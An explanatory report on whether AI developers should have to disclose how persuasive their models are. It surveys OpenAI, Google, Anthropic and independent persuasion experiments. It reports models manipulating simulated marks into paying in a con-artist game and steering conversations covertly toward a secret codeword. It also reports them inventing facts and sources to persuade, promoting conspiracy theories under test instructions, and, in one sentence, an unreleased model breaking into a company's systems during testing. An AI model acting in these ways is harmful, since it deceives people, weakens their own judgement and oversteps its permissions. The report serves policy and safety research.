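# Should AI developers have to disclose how persuasive their models are?

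## What would developers have to disclose, and why is it disputed?

Companies that train large AI models usually test them before release. Some of these tests measure persuasion, meaning how far a model can change what people believe or do by communicating with them. The companies mostly choose which results to publish, often in a system card, which is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. A legal duty to disclose would take away some of that choice by requiring developers to give specified results to the public, their business customers or a regulator.

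Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot and wants to know how persuasive it is. The company recruits several hundred people and asks them what they think of charging drivers to enter the city centre. Some of them then discuss the charge with the chatbot, and others with professional canvassers. The chatbot changes opinions more than the canvassers do. The company files the result and releases the chatbot without telling anyone outside. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports real contests of this kind, in which current models beat both canvassers and champion debaters. Unlike the company in this example, those researchers, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, published what they found.

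How much its silence matters depends on what the test measured, and people use the word "persuasive" for several different things.

### Persuasion, manipulation and influence

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion broadly, to include both rational persuasion, which offers facts, sound reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which exploits people's biases or misrepresents information in ways that damage their ability to decide for themselves. The definition excludes coercion because a person can in principle resist persuasion. A chatbot persuades rationally when it cites real traffic figures from a city with a driving charge, but it manipulates when it invents the figures or exploits a lonely user's fear of disappointing it.

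The line is much harder to draw in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues admit this, and give the example of a fitness coach who explains the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Philosophers have not settled the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with a list of familiar tactics, including charm, exaggeration, guilt trips and nagging, then reviews rival accounts of what they have in common. One popular account defines manipulation as hidden influence, which fits subliminal messages but not nagging, because nagging is done openly.

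A law that required developers to report how manipulative their models are would need a definition of manipulation, and specialists do not agree on one. Measuring the change in average opinion avoids the need for a definition, but it does not distinguish honest influence from dishonest influence. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) set out to study manipulation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, but they called their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because the changes they recorded could have come from either kind of influence.

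Persuasive capability is also distinct from propensity. Capability is how far a model can shift beliefs or behaviour when told to, under stated conditions, while propensity is how often it tries to persuade or manipulate in ordinary use. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and Godbout, 2025) measured attempts separately from success. It had one AI model play the persuader and another its target, while a third judged whether the persuader had tried to persuade. Refusals can also hide a capability. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that several models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory when told to, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for one.

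A model's capability to persuade and its propensity to manipulate have to be measured separately. Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations with people. In one condition they told it to use manipulative tactics, and in another they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. How often the model used such tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. Outsiders would therefore need capability results to judge what a determined customer could get the model to do, and propensity results to judge how it behaves in everyday use.

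Neither measure amounts to influence in the world, which also requires someone to put the model in front of people and those people to pay attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuasiveness is easy to achieve but attention is scarce. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no sign outside the laboratory of effects as large as the experiments imply.

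### How an experiment produces a number

The invented company's test works like this. Each participant rates support for the driving charge on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns people at random to the chatbot, to a canvasser or to a control group, whose members chat about something unrelated, such as cooking. Afterwards everybody rates the charge again. Suppose that the control group now averages 50, the canvassers' group 53 and the chatbot's group 55. The percentage-point shift is the difference from the control group:

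chatbot: 55 − 50 = 5 points

canvassers: 53 − 50 = 3 points

Random assignment lets the company attribute the difference to the conversation, because with enough people the groups should be alike in other respects. The control group also matters, because people's answers drift when they are asked the same question twice. Hackenburg and colleagues used essentially this design, with UK policy questions and a neutral chat as the control.

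A shift of 5 points is an average, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everyone could have moved by 5 points, or one person in ten could have moved by 50 while the rest stayed put. Most people would find the second result more alarming.

The number also depends on choices that the company makes. One is the control condition. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read information cards that favoured one side, instead of having a neutral chat. If cards like that had brought the invented company's control group up to 52, the same chatbot would have scored 3 instead of 5. Another is elicitation, which is the prompting, tools or extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to pack the conversation with information, because earlier research had found that strategy the most effective. A less careful prompt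 would probably produce a lower score, so a company that wanted a low score could easily get one. A useful disclosure would have to include the control condition, the prompts, the topics and the kind of people who took part, along with the shift.

Even an accurate figure of 5 describes only people's opinions just after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect had gone when they asked people again five to ten months later. The figure also doesn't measure behaviour. Someone can become more supportive of a driving charge without voting for it, signing a petition or leaving the car at home. Researchers have to test behaviour separately, for instance by letting participants give away part of a £1 bonus.

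The largest omission may be that the number doesn't reflect whether people would choose to have the conversation at all. Participants in these studies have agreed to talk, usually for money, and the typical conversation in the main experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted 14 minutes. Outside a study, people might not choose to spend that long being argued with. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this changed attitudes about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation did. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force its users into such a conversation. This is strong evidence about political views, but it is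 less relevant to a companion app or a sales assistant, where the user has come for the conversation.

### Who knows, and who could be told

An information asymmetry exists when one side of a relationship knows something relevant that the other side cannot readily learn. The classic example is the used-car market in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). An owner learns from driving a car whether it is a bad one, a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and that a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Every car should be sold, because buyers value it more than its owner does. But at a price of 1, only the owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1 for it. At a lower price, the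 owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car is again worth less to a buyer than the price, so no car is sold at any price. If both sides knew equally little, trade would resume, because the average car would be worth 1 to an owner and 1.5 to a buyer, so the harm comes from the gap in knowledge rather than from ignorance itself. Akerlof thought that government intervention could sometimes leave everyone better off in such markets, though private institutions might also arise to close the gap.

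The invented company is in roughly the same position as the car's owner, but the comparison has limits. Akerlof's buyer wants a good car and fears getting a bad one. A business that uses a chatbot to sell things may want it to be persuasive, which gives the developer good reason to advertise that quality. The same quality may harm the person talking to the chatbot, who may never have dealt with the developer. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes American campaigns experimenting with AI text messages to voters, sometimes to persuade them. A voter who replies to one of these messages is not a customer and has probably never heard of a system card.

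It therefore matters who receives a disclosure. If it were public, its readers would often be journalists and researchers, who could explain it to everyone else. It could also go to deployers, the companies and organisations that build products or services on a developer's model, such as the firm behind a campaign's text messages. They could use the results to decide what limits to put on the product, or to choose the model that is best at selling. Regulators could receive the results too, perhaps in confidence, along with the prompts and raw data that a company would not want its rivals to see. A bare "5 points" would mean little to most users of the invented chatbot, but an official who could compare it with other companies' figures and ask how each ran its test would learn much more.

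### The argument for a duty

The case for a disclosure duty rests on four premises, and evidence can count for or against each of them:

1. Developers hold meaningful measurements of how persuasive their models are.
2. The people affected cannot obtain that information otherwise.
3. The information bears on their choices or their safety.
4. Disclosure would help more than it harms.

Someone can reject one of these without rejecting every kind of duty. If developers have measured nothing worth knowing, they have nothing useful to disclose, and the law would first have to require them to test. If outside researchers can measure persuasiveness just as well, paying them to do it may achieve more than a statute. If publishing the results would itself cause harm, developers could give them to a regulator instead.

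Some developers have measurements. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people. Hilton, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies made a broader claim in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote that the companies possess "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do and had only weak obligations to share it. But the letter was about capabilities and risks in general, and companies may pay less consistent attention to persuasion. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as the tracked capability categories. Persuasion is not among them, though the company may measure it for other purposes.

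It is harder to tell whether the measurements are meaningful. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares two tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o on arguments from a Reddit debating forum. OpenAI's own test placed the model at about the 78th percentile of human contributors, while outside researchers who secretly ran it on the live forum reported the 98th. The results are not directly comparable because the live accounts lied freely about who they were, although a chatbot used for fraud would also lie. Kalla's result suggests the opposite error, so a developer's figure could be too low for one use of a model and much too high for another.

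Once a model is on the market, outsiders can learn a good deal about its persuasiveness without the developer's help. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, tested models from four developers. Before release, outsiders depend on the developer for this information. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an evidence review for policymakers, notes that developers often keep key information proprietary.

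Critics of a disclosure duty can cite Kalla again to argue that if chatbots barely persuade people in everyday use, a laboratory score has little bearing on anyone's choices or safety. One reply is that people seem poor at protecting themselves unaided. Participants in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were largely unable to tell a persuader's accurate claims from its inaccurate ones. Another reply comes from Akbulut and colleagues, who hold that an attempt to manipulate someone is already a harm, whether or not it succeeds, because it tries to get around the person's own reasoning. On that view, it matters how often a model makes the attempt, even if it usually fails.

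The evidence is thinnest on whether disclosure would do more good than harm. One hope is that people will be more on their guard if they know what a model can do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) gives that hope some support, but Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Neither finding is about published persuasiveness scores, which would also be available to campaign managers and swindlers looking for the most persuasive model.

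## How do developers test persuasiveness, and what do they publish?

OpenAI rated the persuasiveness of its major new models and published the tests behind the ratings for less than a year, then dropped the ratings in April 2025. Google added manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025 and later published a large study with human participants. Anthropic ran an early experiment on persuasion in 2024, and other developers have published little on the subject.

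### OpenAI's ratings

The ratings began with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first rules for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release. Persuasion was one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI included it on the grounds that strongly persuasive content is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, but a model could produce content up to its own level of ability at almost no cost.

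The framework set four levels of persuasive capability. A Low model was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and a Medium model was as persuasive as typical human content, such as a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A High model would match a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI called these thresholds speculative, but it could release a model only if the model rated Medium or below with safeguards in place, so a High rating for persuasion alone would have prevented release.

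OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, from August 2024, rated the model "borderline medium" in persuasion and low in the other three categories. The persuasion rating was based on experiments with people. According to DT Next, an Indian news site, OpenAI compared the effect of GPT-4o's articles and chatbots on participants' political opinions with the effect of articles by professional writers. The AI was not more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve cases, and its text marginally crossed a threshold that OpenAI had registered in advance. Its audio clips had 78% of the effect of human audio clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. These experiments were similar to the invented company's test of its chatbot against canvassers, since both measured how far people's opinions moved.

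### Rated arguments

OpenAI's later tests moved away from that design. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes one built on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 4 million members. People post an opinion there, such as that guests should take their shoes off by default, and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". OpenAI's test had five steps:

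1. Collect existing posts from the forum.
2. Collect persuasive replies that people had written to them.
3. Prompt the model to write its own replies.
4. Show human evaluators a post with either a human reply or an AI one, and ask them to grade its persuasiveness from 1 to 5.
5. Gather 3,000 of these grades and compare the two groups.

The result is a percentile, which is the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one. If four human replies get grades of 2, 3, 3 and 5 and the model's reply gets a 4, the model beats three of the four and is at the 75th percentile. OpenAI reported that o1 and three other models were all between the 80th and 90th percentiles. It treated anything above the 95th as clearly superhuman.

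This result is less impressive than it sounds. The evaluators judged how persuasive a reply seemed, but nobody checked whether it changed the evaluators' minds or the original poster's. The percentile also measures how often the model wins, not by how much. If every AI reply got a 4 and every human reply a 3, the model would be at the 100th percentile for being one grade better. On the other hand, OpenAI compared the models with human replies it had chosen as persuasive, so the typical commenter would probably have done worse against the models.

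A second test showed people two short political messages, each written by a different model, and asked which they found more persuasive, as if they had seen both on social media. GPT-4o did better than o1, even though o1 was newer and better at reasoning. The released version of o1 refused to write the messages, so OpenAI used a version without safety training, which won 47.1% of the comparisons. This was sensible if the aim was to measure capability, but the score is for a model that customers could not use.

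A company may test one version of a model and release another. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reports that the company ran its two persuasion tests with human evaluators on a near-final version of the model. The released version had small improvements from post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. OpenAI judged that its risk recommendations still held. That may well be right for a small update, but post-training can make a model more persuasive, and readers have no way to check whether it did here.

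### Two games between chatbots

The other tests in the o1 card involved no people. In MakeMePay, the model being tested played a con artist and GPT-4o played the mark, who had just received $100. OpenAI told the con artist to manipulate the mark into making a payment, and told the mark to be rational about the money. It ran 1,000 conversations for each con artist and recorded how often the mark paid and what share of the available $100,000 the con artist obtained.

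The released version of o1 got a payment in 27% of conversations but collected only 4% of the money available, about $4,000 from 270 payments, or roughly $15 each. Its safety training made no clear difference. The version without it got paid 3 percentage points less often but took slightly more money.

The two measures can also rank models differently. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, reports that GPT-4.5 got paid most often, in 57% of conversations, because it used a strategy of asking for just $2 or $3. Deep research, an OpenAI model built to write long reports, got paid less often but received the largest share of the money, at 21%. A company could make either model look safer by choosing which figure to publish.

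MakeMeSay tests whether a model can steer a conversation without the other player noticing. The model gets a secret codeword, such as "crate", and has to get the other player to say it without saying it first. For example, it might bring up moving house and ask how to pack heavy things. Afterwards the other player learns about the game and tries to guess the codeword. The model wins only if the other player said the codeword and then guesses wrong. OpenAI ran the game 32 times for each codeword, again with GPT-4o as the other player.

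Scores varied widely between models. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, also from February 2025, reports a success rate of 24% for deep research, below GPT-4o's, and 62% for the much smaller o3-mini. GPT-4.5 then reached 72%.

| Model | ChangeMyView percentile | MakeMePay, conversations with a payment | MakeMeSay, success rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 80th to 90th | 27% | about 20% above GPT-4o | Medium |
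| Deep research (February 2025) | 80th to 90th | 36% | 24% | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | none published | 57% | 72% | Medium |

GPT-4.5 was three times as successful as deep research at MakeMeSay, yet OpenAI rated both Medium for persuasion. The persuasion sections of their system cards don't say what score on MakeMeSay or MakeMePay would have counted as High, so it is hard to see what result would have stopped a release. OpenAI based o1's rating on how well it argued, but for deep research it also stressed that the model was slow, expensive and limited in use, and so a poor choice for a mass campaign. Those are good reasons to worry less about deep research, but they are unrelated to how persuasive it is, and a price cut could change them.

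A more basic weakness of the games is that they test persuasion on GPT-4o rather than on people. GPT-4o may fall for tricks that few people would, or resist appeals that would work on a lonely pensioner. The scores are easy to produce and useful for comparing models under identical conditions, but nobody can convert 57% into an expected number of human victims. OpenAI measured opinion change in people for GPT-4o and used human grades of arguments for o1, but its last rating under the old framework, for GPT-4.5, rested only on two games between chatbots.

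OpenAI seems to have been dissatisfied too. Both February cards state that the company was reconsidering its approach, because real persuasion depends not only on persuasive writing but also on personalisation, distribution at scale and how people encounter the content over time. The influence operations OpenAI had caught on its platform often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance, and none of its published tests measured either.

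### Why OpenAI stopped

Seven weeks later OpenAI removed the persuasion category. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI said that the risks of persuasion do not fit that definition and that many of them need society-wide solutions. It said it would handle the rest through its usage policies, which ban political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and by investigating misuse. It also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are.

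The definition cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had included persuasion under the 2023 framework, which set a similar bar of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm or death to many people. So the company must have changed its mind about how much damage persuasion could do, or about whether anyone could measure it. The new framework lists five criteria for tracking a capability: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. But OpenAI did not go through them for persuasion.

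Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay in his AI newsletter, found the argument unconvincing. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but he did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility, and he quoted the company's old description of its Critical level. His reply is strong because in 2023 OpenAI had described a model at that level as a powerful weapon for controlling nation states, which would surely count as severe harm.

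An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the decision better than the company did. Speaking anonymously to Fortune (2025), he said it was reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a less clearly defined risk than help with a chemical or biological weapon. A critic quoted in the same article called the change "a mistake" given the growing persuasive power of language models. The February system cards support the researcher's point that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. One of their tests was a word game against GPT-4o, and winning it is probably not a good enough reason to hold back a model.

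However, the new framework did cover some risks that are hard to measure. Its Research Categories were for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but did not yet qualify for tracking. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons there, partly because it could not fully study them without classified information. It could have put persuasion there too, and Mowshowitz objected that it had not.

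OpenAI promised to publish capability evaluations for each tracked category with every major release, and to share summaries of its findings on Research Categories where feasible. Persuasion was in neither group, so neither promise covered it. For anyone outside the company, this mattered as much as the loss of the rating. The difficulty of measuring persuasion is a good reason not to base release decisions on weak tests, but a much weaker reason to stop publishing their results.

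### Harmful manipulation returns to the list

In May 2026, OpenAI returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The EU code requires signatories to address the risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI lists this risk alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. A companion chatbot that persuades one lonely user to hand over his savings might fit the definition, but it is unlike the coordinated campaigns OpenAI gives as examples.

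For the other three risks, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm and describes three tiers of capability, with examples of what a model at each tier could do. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than evaluation before it. The lack of tiers leaves a gap in the procedure, because OpenAI says it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards.

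The preference for monitoring is defensible. Monitoring can detect the repeated exposure and emotional reliance that the old tests missed, and it covers what people do with a model rather than what they might do. If Kalla is right that chatbots change political views far less in everyday use than in experiments, watching everyday use is the better way to measure their influence. But monitoring starts only when people are already talking to the model, and the company sees only what happens on its own systems. A voter who gets a text message written by a model may never appear in any log that OpenAI would think to examine. Outsiders also can't repeat OpenAI's investigations the way they can repeat a test of a released model, because OpenAI holds the logs and the conversations are private.

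OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, which gives it a chance to bring persuasion back, but its announcement does not mention the subject. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, deals with monitoring, alignment and security, and promises to "evolve" the framework to cover more of the training process. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) explains that two events prompted the change: an upcoming model called Astra appeared to be nearing the critical threshold for cyberattacks, and another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing.

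Nothing OpenAI has published since then suggests that the rewrite will restore the category. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI still judged the model against the existing framework's threshold for cyberattacks. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, has sections on containing models during research, on testing and monitoring them inside the company, and on preventing misuse after release, but none on persuasion. The GPT-6.2 system card, also from November, still listed the three tracked categories of April 2025.

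### Google DeepMind

When OpenAI dropped persuasion, Mowshowitz complained that the other companies' frameworks had never included it. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the rules under which Google tests its most advanced models. It set a "critical capability level" for manipulation, the point at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless Google took precautions. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result.

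The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still lists manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It describes the concern as models with "high manipulative capabilities" that someone could misuse in ways that might reasonably cause large-scale harm. Google assesses each new frontier model against this level of capability before first releasing it outside the company, and sets a lower alert threshold to give it some warning. The framework thus commits Google to evaluating models before release, which OpenAI considers less useful than monitoring.

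The 2026 version introduced a lower set of "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe. Google set these levels for weapons and for risks from AI research and misaligned models, but not for manipulation. A model that was good at talking people into bad investments, but couldn't do so on a catastrophic scale, could therefore fall below every level Google has set.

Google requires a new assessment of an updated model only if the update brings meaningful new abilities or a material improvement in performance that could undermine the company's earlier conclusion. To decide, Google looks at factors such as the model's size and scores on general benchmarks, and it may also run lighter versions of its risk tests. These checks might not detect an update that made a model more persuasive but no better at mathematics or programming.

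The framework also lets Google conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if other companies' models that are already public are just as capable and have few safeguards. To judge this for manipulation, Google has to know how manipulative its rivals' models are. It can test them itself, but it would know more if the rivals published their results, so a disclosure duty might help developers as well as the public.

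Google's most detailed publication on persuasion is a March 2026 paper by Akbulut and colleagues. Its nine studies covered public policy, finance and health in each of Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro could change what people believed and did, but the results differed by subject and country. A finding about public policy in Britain may therefore be weak evidence about finance in India, and a single score for a model would leave out most of what a regulator would want to know.

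That study appeared as research months after the model's release. Google had concluded in its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that the model did not reach the critical level for manipulation. Such a conclusion shows whether a model has reached that level, but it does not help a bank that wants to know whether the model behind its new assistant pushes customers harder than the previous one did.

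### Anthropic and the others

Anthropic published its main study of persuasiveness, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, in April 2024. Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues had 3,832 people rate their agreement with a claim, read a short argument for it, and rate their agreement again. They chose 28 topics on which few people would have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. People wrote some of the arguments, and several generations of Anthropic's Claude models wrote the others. Newer models were more persuasive than older ones, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between the newest, Claude 3 Opus, and the human writers.

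The researchers also prompted the models in several ways, and the most persuasive arguments came from a prompt that let the model invent facts and sources. As a control, some participants read arguments against settled facts, such as the freezing point of water, and these arguments changed almost no one's mind. Anthropic released the data. Unlike OpenAI's ChangeMyView test, the study measured whether readers changed their own minds. But each participant read only one message, and a chatbot that can answer objections may be more persuasive.

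Anthropic did not make the study a standard part of its system cards. Its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 covered subjects such as weapons, autonomy and the model's alignment in more than a hundred pages, but included no comparable measure of how far the model could shift opinions. Cards from later that year scored how often models deceived or flattered users in simulated conversations, which measures their propensity to do so rather than their ability to persuade.

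xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported a score at MakeMeSay in its model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, so OpenAI's game outlived OpenAI's own use of it for ratings. A score at the same game should in principle allow comparison between companies, but only if they use the same codewords and the same model as the target. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, dealt with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons and left persuasion out.

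The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba published technical reports with their main models in 2025, mostly about training methods and benchmark scores. The most relevant Chinese work came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested a range of Chinese and Western models for persuasion and manipulation, among other risks, and put most of them in a "yellow zone", its middle level of concern. Anyone can download many of the Chinese models and test them without the developer's permission, so the lack of official figures is less serious than it would be for a closed model.

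The published results are hard to compare because one company reports a percentile, another reports a change in agreement, and a third reports only that its model is below a threshold. A deployer could not use them to rank models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

| Developer | Test | Published result | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Graded arguments until early 2025, and games between chatbots | GPT-4.5, February 2025: Medium, with 57% at MakeMePay and 72% at MakeMeSay | Rules of the games, sample sizes and scores, but no stated score for a High rating |
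| Google DeepMind | Conversations with people, compared with information cards | Gemini 3 Pro, March 2026: able to change beliefs and behaviour, with results that varied by subject and country | Full research paper, and a conclusion about the critical level in the model's safety report |
| Anthropic | Agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument | Claude 3 Opus, April 2024: no statistically clear difference from human writers | Method, prompts and data |
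| xAI | MakeMeSay | Grok 4, August 2025: a success rate | A score in a model card |
| Meta | None in its 2025 framework | None in its 2025 framework | None |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | None in the reports on their main 2025 models | None of their own, though the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese models | None from the developers |

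## How persuasive have independent experiments found AI to be?

The strongest evidence about current models comes from researchers outside the companies that train them. In typed conversations with people who have agreed to take part, the best models now change opinions more than expert human persuaders. Studies closer to everyday politics have found much smaller effects, and different automated tests produce rankings of the most persuasive models that barely match.

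### AI against the experts

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues published four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, under conditions meant to help the humans do well. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people, and the researchers registered their plans before collecting any data. The human persuaders included top performers from an online persuasion tournament, canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies that everyone would argue about, and the best performers won up to £1,000. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

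| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
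| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of paid research and 7 of practice | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points. Among participants who began opposed to a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Coaching let debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards, they wrote more and cited more facts but did not become significantly more persuasive.

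The AI seems to have won by writing so much so quickly. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. Counting only accurate claims gave a worse prediction, which suggests that false claims can also help persuade people.

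This explanation also limits how widely the result applies. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, far slower than people talk, and the chat software stopped them from pasting in prepared answers. AI's lead might be much smaller over people who can speak, such as canvassers on a doorstep.

People may also resist an AI less than they resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to another human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. One topic was whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people might argue harder about something they care about.

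In the last of Hackenburg's four experiments, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, people donated about 21p more after talking to the AI and 7p more after talking to a canvasser. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated. The effects on opinions lasted slightly better. Over five to ten months, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

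Earlier research had found no general advantage for AI. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), but the results differed a lot between studies. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. Hackenburg's team used much newer models in live conversation, so the two findings are compatible. Evidently, though, a figure for AI in general can go out of date within a year or so.

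### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg also led an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), on what makes some models more persuasive than others. More than 42,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 models, and their opinions moved by about 10 points on average, according to Simon. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

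Post-training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to each person had a much smaller effect. For a model that shifts opinions by 10 points, a 51% increase adds about 5 points, roughly the gap between AI and elite debaters in the later experiments. A model that a customer has retrained could therefore be far more persuasive than the developer's score for the released version suggests.

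The researchers also checked nearly half a million of the models' claims. According to the London School of Economics news item *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, arguments packed with information were the most persuasive, but they tended to become less accurate as the models added more. A company that trained an AI sales assistant to be more convincing might unintentionally make it less truthful.

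Costello and colleagues tested whether the truth gives a persuader any advantage. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o and measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
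|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard, with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

The standard safeguards made little difference. One participant was 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and 99% confident after the standard model argued for it. After a second conversation corrected the model's false claims, the participant's confidence fell to 10%. On average, these corrections also left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

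Instructing the model to be accurate removed most of its ability to promote conspiracy theories but barely reduced its ability to debunk them. The instruction is a useful safeguard for an honest company, but a propagandist would leave it out. GPT-4o's score for promoting conspiracy theories therefore depends on its instructions, even with the same kind of participants and the same scale.

In the first experiment, the model changed belief by similar amounts on average whether it argued for or against a theory, but it moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory and only 7% when it argued for one. If a developer published only the averages, readers would miss this difference.

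### Opinions and actions

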